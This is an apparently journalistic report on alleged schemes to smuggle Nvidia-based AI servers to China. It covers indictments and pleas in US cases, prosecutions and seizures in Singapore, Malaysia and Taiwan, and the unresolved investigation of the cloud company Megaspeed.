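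As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed the auditors' access together with Company-1's executives, and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

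When Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, the auditors found servers in the warehouse. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and the real machines were already in China. According to the release, the defendants staged "thousands" of such replicas at sites where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases.

The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December. Prosecutors say that before the inspection, Sun and another broker unboxed dummies and used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the boxes and the dummies. They then packed the dummies into Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

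The stickers mattered because inspectors match serial numbers against records, and a sticker can be moved to an empty case. Plugging in a few machines would have exposed the trick, but inspectors have little reason to do that when servers are boxed in a warehouse. Company-1 also needed an excuse for leaving so many expensive machines unused, which may explain the false leases.

If the count of thousands of dummy servers is accurate, it suggests that Company-1 sent on more than $510 million worth of real ones. An H100 server cost about $281,000 in the Earthmade case, so $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or fewer if many held the costlier B200. Company-1 would not need thousands of dummies to stand in for 1,800 servers, but prosecutors may have counted the same dummies at more than one inspection. This is a rough estimate from a loosely worded allegation, not a figure from prosecutors.

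Super Micro says the defendants deceived it and broke its policies. The company cut ties with all three, Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation with outside lawyers and consultants.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts covering export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The March charges had not included obstruction. Sun made an agreement with prosecutors, but they have not disclosed whether he will cooperate. His sentencing is due in September 2027.

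Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it proves nothing against Liaw, who pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, or against Chang, who has not appeared in court. The court set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* still described the allegations as not established in court, which is right for Liaw and Chang but does not account for Sun's plea.

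### Earthmade and the 27 servers

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a company in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. A federal indictment filed on 29 September 2026 accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, and agents arrested him two days later. Prosecutors say he gave manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight forwarders there to send the servers on (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). They say his customers included the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates the alleged scheme to 2023 and 2024.

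Details of only one order are public. Earthmade sent a US manufacturer a purchase order for 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. A packing list shows the servers leaving the Los Angeles area for Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say that soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

If each server held the usual eight chips, the order came to 216 H100s at about $35,000 each, including the rest of the server. A participant's written account is better evidence than a customs code or a gap in an inventory because it gives the destination. The email would also mean that someone in the Malaysian government learned of the diversion long before the US charges. But the order accounts for only about 2.5% of the $300 million, and the public knows the email only from the prosecutors' description.

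The payments cover much more of the total. Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. Shipping companies are unlikely to want AI servers, so they were probably passing on a hidden buyer's money. The bank records alone don't show where the servers went, and the defence may dispute what the payments were for.

Lui faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling goods out of the United States and conspiring to launder money. The Los Angeles Times could not reach him, and the available court documents did not yet list a lawyer for him. The reports of his arrest mention no plea.

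### Hao Global and the million-dollar ransom

The Texas case is much smaller, but it includes a guilty plea from the main buyer and a detailed sworn account from an investigator. Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024. He then started buying controlled chips using a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Hao Global bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips and paid $53 million.

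The seller was Lenovo, the Chinese-American computer maker, according to The Wire China, which traced the purchases through Hsu's plea agreement and other court papers. In October 2024 Hsu ordered 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that each link up to eight chips, or up to 480 in total) for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance team they were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. That November a courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Lenovo says it made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who lied about his identity and paperwork.

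Hsu told Lenovo that a $55.6 million order of 300 baseboards was for an AI company in Thailand, but according to court papers the buyer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. In February 2025 BIS agents stopped the initial shipment in Atlanta. A month later Hao Global was still collecting chips from Lenovo, and it is unclear whether Lenovo knew about the seizure by then.

According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the affidavit of a BIS special agent, the chips then went through warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with the SANDKYAN ones. A shipping company declared the goods as "adapters" bound for Canada. In its export filings, it gave the destination as an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport, claimed that the goods needed no licence, and left the classification code blank. The filings began on 12 March 2025 but, according to Fox,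 agents examined them only in May, after someone told them about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse.

An undercover agent visited the warehouse on 12 May and watched two men change the labels. One told him that it was for "export purposes". When BIS removed the goods, the intended recipients thought the agent had stolen them. One offered him $1 million for their return, to be paid after an inspection. Benlin Yuan, who headed the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised the inspectors and agreed that they would not mention China. Six inspectors arrived on 27 May, opened the boxes and checked the contents against a list that included 91 H200 baseboards. The $1 million was then wired to a government-controlled bank account. Three trucks came for the goods the next morning, and BIS detained everything. Fox valued the GPU boards and servers at about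 $30.3 million.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said this was the first conviction in an AI diversion case, as KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

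Yuan and Fanyue Gong, whom prosecutors accuse of running the relabelling, pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston. Their lawyers did not respond to The Wire China. Much of the evidence about the warehouse comes from an undercover agent and surveillance footage, but Yuan's defence can still dispute what he knew. In some of the alleged messages, he asks what the Hong Kong company had to do with the goods.

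The $160 million in this case includes orders that never left the United States. Ganjei said investigators had kept about $100 million of it from going overseas, so at most about $60 million could have left the country. Only the November 2024 shipment has been publicly traced to Hong Kong. Prosecutors unsealed the case the day President Trump announced the opening of H200 sales to China, which would not have protected Hsu because he had no licence.

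### Orders that fell through

Prosecutors in Georgia accuse three men of trying to buy servers for China through Thai companies, but the men never got any. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company in October 2023 for about $170 million, and 600 of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate saying the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million of the $170 million.

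When the seller scheduled a compliance review, English asked it to add his alleged partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to the emails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" nobody from the Thai buyer was copied in. The chip manufacturer then tried to verify the Thai end user but could not, and the sale collapsed. In April 2024 English tried to order another 500 servers for a different Thai company, but that sale also failed.

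Investigators have messages in which English wrote that he had faked company details weeks earlier, and Zheng told Kelly to remove China from a message seeking partners, saying "no one can hold it as evidence". The messages support the claim that the men knew where the chips would go. Conspiracy is a crime even if nothing ships, but the $170 million does not belong in any total of smuggled goods.

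CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying the outcome shows "that our due diligence process works well", since the buyers received no GPUs from Nvidia. The case shows that a seller can stop a large diversion by asking who the end user is, but it is weaker evidence that this works against more careful buyers. Company-1 was already buying from Super Micro in 2024, the same year English's orders failed, and it allegedly had insiders to answer such questions for it.

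Prosecutors describe Janford Realtor, a Florida company, as a front. According to Particle.news' *DOJ Charges Four in Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*, the defendants in the case sent about 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Those chips are equivalent to about 120 H100s. Investigators stopped attempts to export 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* dates the conspiracy from September 2023 and gives the route as Malaysia and Thailand.

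### Who gets caught, and when

All six cases have a strong link to the United States. Most of the defendants bought from American sellers or shipped from American warehouses, and prosecutors emphasise that Super Micro assembled many of Company-1's servers in the United States. This is probably because US agents can get warrants, bank records and export filings there. Shipments that never touch the country leave few such records. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, whereas the Texas ring worked in the United States, "where law enforcement is much more active". He asked how many more schemes like it there were.

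The table leaves out every smuggler who was never caught, so it is not enough to answer Heim's question. Researchers who estimate the total have to assume a detection rate. The cases are better evidence of how smuggling works. They show that false end users got past several sellers, and Hsu's plea puts that beyond reasonable dispute in at least one case. They also show that detection depends partly on chance. Erich Grunewald, the co-author of the verification proposals described earlier, told The Wire China that the Texas ring came to light because someone reported it "out of the goodness of their heart". He favours a bill before Congress that would reward people who report export violations.

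Cases also take a long time to become public. The next table shows the delay from the first alleged shipment, or from the narrowest date range available where prosecutors have not given that shipment's date.

| Case | Dates used | Time to public charge |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to August 2025 | 34 months |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 to November 2025 | 13 months |
| Hao Global | November 2024 to December 2025 | 13 months |
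| Super Micro | Between October 2023 and April 2025, to March 2026 | 11 to 29 months |
| Earthmade | During 2023, to October 2026 | 33 to 45 months |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | No shipment; first order October 2023, to March 2026 | 29 months from the order |

The lower figure for Super Micro is almost certainly too short because it starts with the $510 million batch, and prosecutors say the scheme had grown "more brazen over time" by then. In the ALX case, the delay let the business continue. Its alleged shipments ran until July 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. The chips included H100s and GeForce RTX 4090 gaming cards, and the defendants never applied for a licence, according to Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China*.

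Investigators usually know about a scheme before the public does. BIS stopped Hao Global's chips in Atlanta three months after the company's first shipment, and agents arrested Hsu in May 2025, but the court papers stayed sealed until December. Some of the delay before a case becomes public comes from prosecutors protecting an investigation, so the authorities were unaware of the scheme for less time than the delay suggests.

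The two 13-month cases may also make prosecutions look faster than they usually are. Both sets of shipments began in late 2024, and only quick prosecutions from that period could be public by December 2026. A scheme that began in November 2024 and took as long as Earthmade's would become public between August 2027 and August 2028. None of the schemes in the table began after 2024, and only the Super Micro case involves Blackwell chips. The delay alone would produce this pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that smuggling fell in 2025 or 2026.

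More charges may follow. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reported in December 2026 that prosecutors had asked Nvidia for information about Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, a company they have not charged. Its unnamed sources said that prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness. Nvidia says it cooperates with all government requests for information, and chief executive Jensen Huang told lawmakers that it has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

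## What have Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan done?

When a server never passes through the United States, prosecution falls mostly to local authorities, and Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan do not prosecute breaches of US export controls. Singapore instead charges people with lying to the companies that sold them the servers, Taiwan charges them with breach of trust and forgery, and Malaysia seizes servers that travel without a Malaysian permit. A court in any of these countries could convict a smuggler without deciding whether the chips reached China.

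### Singapore: fraud on the supplier

Singapore's own export controls, under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, follow multilateral arrangements such as those of the UN Security Council, while the American chip controls are unilateral. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce unilateral controls but expected companies there to take them into account, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls", but added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to evade them, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

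The police therefore charge fraud by false representation, with the server maker as the victim. American rules still matter indirectly, because they are a large part of why a server maker asks who the end user is. A sale between two willing parties would probably not be fraud, because a supplier that knew where its servers were going has not been deceived.

Singapore's main prosecution concerns the Aperia Group, three related companies that bought servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. In February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. The authorities charged three of the nine over transactions that Fortune put at about $390 million, and the case has since grown.

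| Date | Charged | Alleged offences |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aperia's chief executive; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales; Li Ming, controller of a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud |
| April 2026 | Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer | Fraud |
| July 2026 | Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech, Aperia Cloud Services (II), Luxuriate Your Life | False representation |
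| July 2026 | Wei, Lim and Woon again; Li again | Fraud and money laundering; for Li, fraud and fraudulent trading |
| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Acquiring the benefits of crime |

The charges, as reported, do not mention DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer named in the headline. DeepSeek says it acquired its Nvidia processors before the controls took effect. Singapore's authorities say the case began with an anonymous tip, and the Ministry of Home Affairs says no foreign government asked for the investigation, although press reports often trace it to an American inquiry into DeepSeek.

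According to the charges reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, Wei, Lim and Woon told the three suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly posed as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life when he dealt with Super Micro in November 2023, and said the company would keep the servers and lease them out. The police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. They allege that Wei bought it with more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). Wei's lawyer called the charges mistaken.

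The November charges extend the case to Aperia's customers. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, and the police say the two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 purchases between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi faces one charge for each purchase. The theory is that if Aperia obtained the servers by lying, they are the benefits of a crime, and anyone who buys them with reasonable grounds to believe so commits an offence. This lets the police pursue the next buyer without showing where the servers ended up. The charges against Shi also depend on those against Aperia, since the servers are not criminal proceeds if nobody deceived the suppliers. Shi's lawyer told the court that his client was cooperating, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. The next hearing is on 4 January 2027. Reports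 of the hearings so far record no plea from any of the five people or six companies.

The contents of the 917 servers are uncertain. The police say only that they may have held Nvidia chips, while Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes them as containing restricted Nvidia hardware. Fakti, relaying Channel NewsAsia, puts their total value at just over $100 million, or about $110,000 each. An H100 server cost $281,000 in the Earthmade case, so unless the price was unusually low, many of these machines probably held weaker or fewer chips. The total is only about a quarter of the $390 million reported in 2025, so most of the transactions first linked to the case may have involved other buyers.

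The servers' destination is even less certain. In March 2025 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said they had gone to Malaysia and that the question was whether they had stayed there. Twenty months later his ministry said the inquiry was still open. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, the ministry said police could not rely on what companies had declared in Singapore and needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up. It said Super Micro had given "limited cooperation", and that police had asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025 and received little. These complaints concern Singapore's wider investigation, which includes the cloud company Megaspeed. If they are accurate, Singapore is struggling to get evidence from a company it regards as a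 victim of fraud and from the US government, whose rules the fraud was meant to evade. Wong said in November 2026 that the two governments were working on a way to share information so that "America can do its own enforcement".

### The 22% of Nvidia's revenue

Singapore drew suspicion partly because Nvidia attributed about 22% of its revenue to the country in one quarter of its 2025 financial year, more than to any other country except the United States. Tan told Parliament that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and that large companies and the government used most of those goods there.

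Nvidia says the gap arises because its accounts list customers by billing location. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs and Singapore laws*, a spokesperson said many multinational companies handle their invoices in Singapore for chips that go elsewhere, mainly to the United States and other Western countries. Fortune reported a similar gap in March 2025, with about 18% of revenue billed to Singapore and 1–2% shipped there.

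The explanation shows that the 22% does not measure smuggling, but it doesn't establish where the chips went, because a server shipped to Malaysia and then smuggled to China would also count as shipped "elsewhere". The low delivery figure does not rule out large frauds. Nvidia's revenue for that financial year was about $130 billion, so even 1% would be $1.3 billion, more than three times the sum first linked to the Aperia case.

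Neither percentage is much evidence about Aperia, because Aperia bought from server makers and Nvidia would normally have billed them for the chips. Those sales would raise Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue only if the server makers had their own invoices sent there. A smuggler who buys complete servers can therefore have almost no effect on Nvidia's revenue figures for the country where he works.

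### Malaysia: a permit for goods leaving or passing through

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore in controlling the chips themselves. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to make sure servers reached the data centres they were meant for. That July the trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* explains that the chips were not yet on the country's list of strategic items, so the ministry relied on a requirement to notify officials at least 30 days before moving unlisted goods. The ministry was still considering whether to add the chips to the list.

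Malaysia's permit rule applies to goods that leave the country or pass through it, and Malaysian officials decide who gets a permit. A Chinese company that rents servers in a Malaysian data centre does not need one. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* overstates the rule by calling it an extension of US export controls in practice.

The permit rule gives Malaysian customs an easier case to prove than Singapore's police have. Moving the chips without a permit is itself a violation, so officers don't have to prove that a supplier was deceived or where the chips were ultimately going. Malaysia did not yet have this rule at the time of the alleged Earthmade diversions.

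Customs officers made two large seizures of servers in 2026 in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport, where goods can wait for another flight without formally entering the country. On 5 June they found 72 servers worth about $13 million, declared as computer components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. On 15 October they found 30 more, worth about $12.2 million, declared as electronic components. The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said the October shipment came from one Asian country and was bound for another. Customs said a syndicate had routed it through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the onward journey, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

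Aspalila linked both seizures to a network behind at least five cases, involving chips worth more than 100 million ringgit (about $25 million) in total, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. The June and October shipments account for about that much, so the other cases were probably small. The total is about a twentieth of the value of what US prosecutors say Super Micro's staff and their partners diverted in three weeks of 2025.

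Customs has not disclosed the chip model, the countries at either end of the route or the intended recipient. The June servers were worth about $180,000 each and the October ones about $407,000, so the October shipment may have held newer chips. Tom's Hardware points out that China is the most likely destination, but that is an inference from where smugglers can sell at a high price. Officials called in a Malaysian company that had handled the October shipment, and AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips* reported no arrests as of 28 October.

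Both shipments were in transit through Malaysia under false descriptions, which an officer can discover by opening a box. A company that imports servers openly, installs them and later ships some elsewhere is harder to catch. Malaysia's trade ministry is still examining whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, did this.

### Taiwan: nine indictments over 130 Blackwell servers

Taiwan classes advanced chips as strategic high-tech goods, but exporting them to China without permission is generally not a crime. Lai Chung-chiang, who leads a Taipei think tank that wants stricter rules, explained at a news conference that Taiwan's list of restricted destinations for high-end chips contains only Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria (Taipei Times, 2026). For other destinations, he said, an exporter who breaks the Foreign Trade Act faces only a fine, unless prosecutors can prove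 the seller knew the goods were meant for developing weapons.

Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung therefore charged breach of trust and forgery when they indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary and the chief executive of Albatron, a listed company that distributes Super Micro's servers. The authorities are seeking the person in charge of the buyer, Flying Tiger Technology. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the number as eight because the ninth defendant faces only a related charge, over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. Some later accounts date the case to September, possibly because the OECD's database of AI incidents lists it under 1 September.

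Prosecutors say Flying Tiger first got onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers, by means they have not disclosed. The Taiwanese news site UDN's account of the indictment, *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人*, describes how the group allegedly got past the remaining checks. One of the Super Micro managers explained the review process in advance so that Flying Tiger could prepare its documents. Albatron advanced the purchase money, which kept Super Micro from examining where Flying Tiger's funds came from. A project manager at Chief Telecom, a data-centre company, made it look as if Flying Tiger was renting space there, and a price quotation served as the lease. On 8 September 2025 Flying Tiger's president signed a statement naming the company as end user and Taiwan as the place of installation. Two days later, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro, some of whom knew nothing of the plan, inspected the site. Super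 Micro then agreed to sell 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

| Date in 2026 | Servers | Alleged route |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Directly from Taiwan to China |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia |
| 2 and 12 February | 24 | Through Indonesia |
| 11 April | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong |
| Stopped before export | 56 | Declared for Japan |

The 74 servers that allegedly arrived are equal to about 1,300 H100s. The permit requirement worked for the other 56 once customs officers grew suspicious and asked for the export permit. The customs agent allegedly pasted together pages from Super Micro's website to support an application, but the case came to light before the trade authority had ruled on the application. UDN does not explain how 16 servers had left directly for China about three months earlier.

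Taiwan acted faster than the United States did in its cases. Taiwanese prosecutors had detained the first three suspects by May 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*, and the indictments came seven months after the first shipment, compared with at least 13 months in the US cases. Catching 56 servers at the border probably helped, since it gave investigators the goods and the paperwork before the scheme was over. Unlike the schemes in the US cases, this one allegedly began after 2024, and it was still moving Blackwell chips in April 2026.

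Flying Tiger's operators made about $21.2 million on the 74 servers after purchase costs, or about $287,000 a server, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, a report on the prosecutors' statement. The two Super Micro managers received sales bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000. Prosecutors say the company did not know the buyers were Chinese when it paid the bonuses.

Two defendants confessed to all the charges and cooperated, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). Their confessions make this the strongest of the Asian cases, and it is the only one in which the authorities say outright that the servers reached Chinese buyers. The confessions do not show what the others knew. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the central figure in releasing the chips and allege that he hid Flying Tiger's shortage of money and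 the Chinese source of its payments. They are seeking the maximum sentence of five years in prison for him. Nvidia says it investigated thoroughly and found no sign that its employee knew of the diversion, according to World Journal's *Nvidia員工涉轉賣高階伺服器*.

Taiwan's charges treat Nvidia and Super Micro as victims, just as Singapore's fraud charges treat the suppliers there. Prosecutors can use such charges against employees who deceive their own company, but not against a Taiwanese company that owns its servers outright and chooses to sell them to China.

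Economic affairs minister Kung Ming-hsin said on 12 October 2026 that Taiwan plans to close this gap by adding AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled items, which would make shipping restricted AI hardware to China a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, he linked the change to commitments in Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States but would not say when it would take effect.

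## What is known about Megaspeed, and what is only alleged?

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, reportedly imported more Nvidia hardware than any other company in Southeast Asia, and the United States is investigating whether it sent some of that hardware to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no government has charged it. *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026), a Reuters report published by NDTV, notes that nobody has publicly found that the company broke the rules.

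The evidence of chips in China is weaker for the larger quantities. Documents place a few hundred chips at a site in Shanghai linked to Megaspeed's former head. Customs records show billions of dollars' worth of hardware arriving in Southeast Asia, but not where it went next. A press report puts the number of chips sent to China at 240,000.

### A game company's unit becomes a cloud company

In 2023, Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, took over the Singapore unit of the Chinese game company 7Road and renamed it Megaspeed. She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed is a neocloud, a company that buys AI servers and rents out their computing capacity. Its clients include the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Renting to Chinese companies outside China was widely considered lawful at the time.

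In 2024 Megaspeed had seven foreign subsidiaries, three of them in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *马来西亚否认已为Megaspeed开脱，正在调查芯片非法再出口问题*. The most important is Speedmatrix, which imports servers and installs them in Malaysian data centres where it rents space.

Megaspeed's total assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, according to Singapore company records cited in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*. Liabilities rose to nearly $3 billion, so the company had almost no capital of its own. Revenue was $294 million. A real cloud company could show the same pattern, because it buys servers before it collects rent on them, but the accounts raise the question of who provided the money.

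The company's expansion later stalled. Bridge Data Centres gave another client 68.4 megawatts of Malaysian capacity that it had reserved for Megaspeed. In August 2026 a land seller in Johor sent a default notice to MSFusion, another Malaysian subsidiary, over 225.9 million ringgit (about $55 million) in late payments. MSFusion paid in September, and the seller did not say where the money came from, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026).

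### Four governments, no finding

The US Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened it in 2024 after its monitoring detected signs of possible diversion. The New York Times, as cited by Mint, reported that an official had visited a Malaysian data centre owned by Megaspeed and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. On 24 June, BIS inspectors visited Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges, according to Business Today.

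BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, MSFusion and four other companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. That wording could also describe a company that had never diverted anything. The seven include Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba unit in Singapore. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said the unit had never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

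Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's chip purchases. BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will now review licences for Megaspeed with a presumption of denial. If so, the omission affects only weaker chips.

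Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025. According to The Straits Times, the Ministry of Home Affairs said it first learned of American interest in the company on the day of the BIS inspection. By that account, both governments were investigating Megaspeed for about four months before Singapore knew about the American inquiry.

In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed and barred her from returning to Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs said the evidence was lacking because it had received limited information from the United States and elsewhere, according to Berita Harian's *MHA*. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom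 has been in Singapore since the investigation began. They want to know whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia then went elsewhere.

In December 2025, Megaspeed said that inspections by Malaysia's trade ministry, BIS and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. But the ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its visits were routine monitoring, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. It is now checking with customs whether any of the imported chips left the country. Even if some did, Speedmatrix might not have broken Malaysia's permit rule, which dates only from July 2025. Shipments before then would be an offence if, for example, the company lied to customs about them.

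*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a single unnamed senior Indonesian government official, who said that police had searched Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at the FBI's request. Officers found server racks, apparently still packed, but no GPUs. The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet.

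There are several reasons for caution. The unit's listed address is a fifth-floor office in Jakarta that it shares with a data-centre company, and Megaspeed also rents space in an industrial estate outside the city. If police searched only the office, the absence of GPUs there is weak evidence that they were diverted. Trade records cited by the Financial Times put billions of dollars' worth of hardware in Malaysia, which casts doubt on the claim that most of it went to Indonesia. Moving the chips by private jet would also have taken many flights, as half of the GPUs that Bloomberg counted would fill about 8,500 eight-chip servers. Some retellings have made the search sound more damaging. NDTV, for example, describes racks "stripped" of their GPUs, whereas the original source thought the GPUs had never been installed.

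### The $4.6 billion in imports

The best evidence of scale is a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation, which used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to count the Nvidia GPUs Megaspeed imported between 2023 and November 2025. It found at least 136,000, worth $4.6 billion. More than half were Blackwell chips, according to Thairath. Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 GPUs when it checked Megaspeed's data centres. Bloomberg described the gap as "tens of thousands" of chips, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*.

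The import count is fairly reliable, because Megaspeed could import the chips openly and had little reason to hide them from Malaysian customs. The gap of about 50,000 is harder to interpret. Some of the chips could have been in warehouses, as the boxes found in 2024 suggest, or at sites Nvidia did not visit. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would also appear in both countries' import data, so Bloomberg would have counted it twice unless it corrected for this. The rest may have gone to China. Nvidia's count could also be too high, since prosecutors in the Super Micro case say smugglers fooled inspectors with dummy servers.

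Later reports differ on which companies and period the $4.6 billion covers. C4ADS (2026) starts the period in 2022, before the company was called Megaspeed, and cites Bloomberg and the New York Times for the figure. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, from October 2025, gave a smaller total for the Malaysian subsidiary alone.

| Original report | Importer | Period | Value |
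|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, October 2025 | Malaysian subsidiary | From 2023 | Nearly $2 billion |
| Bloomberg, December 2025 | Megaspeed, into Malaysia and Indonesia | 2023 to November 2025 | At least $4.6 billion |
| C4ADS, September 2026 | Megaspeed | 2022 to 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| The Information, November 2026 | Megaspeed, with Speedmatrix listed separately | 2023 to 2025 | $4.6 billion plus $2 billion |
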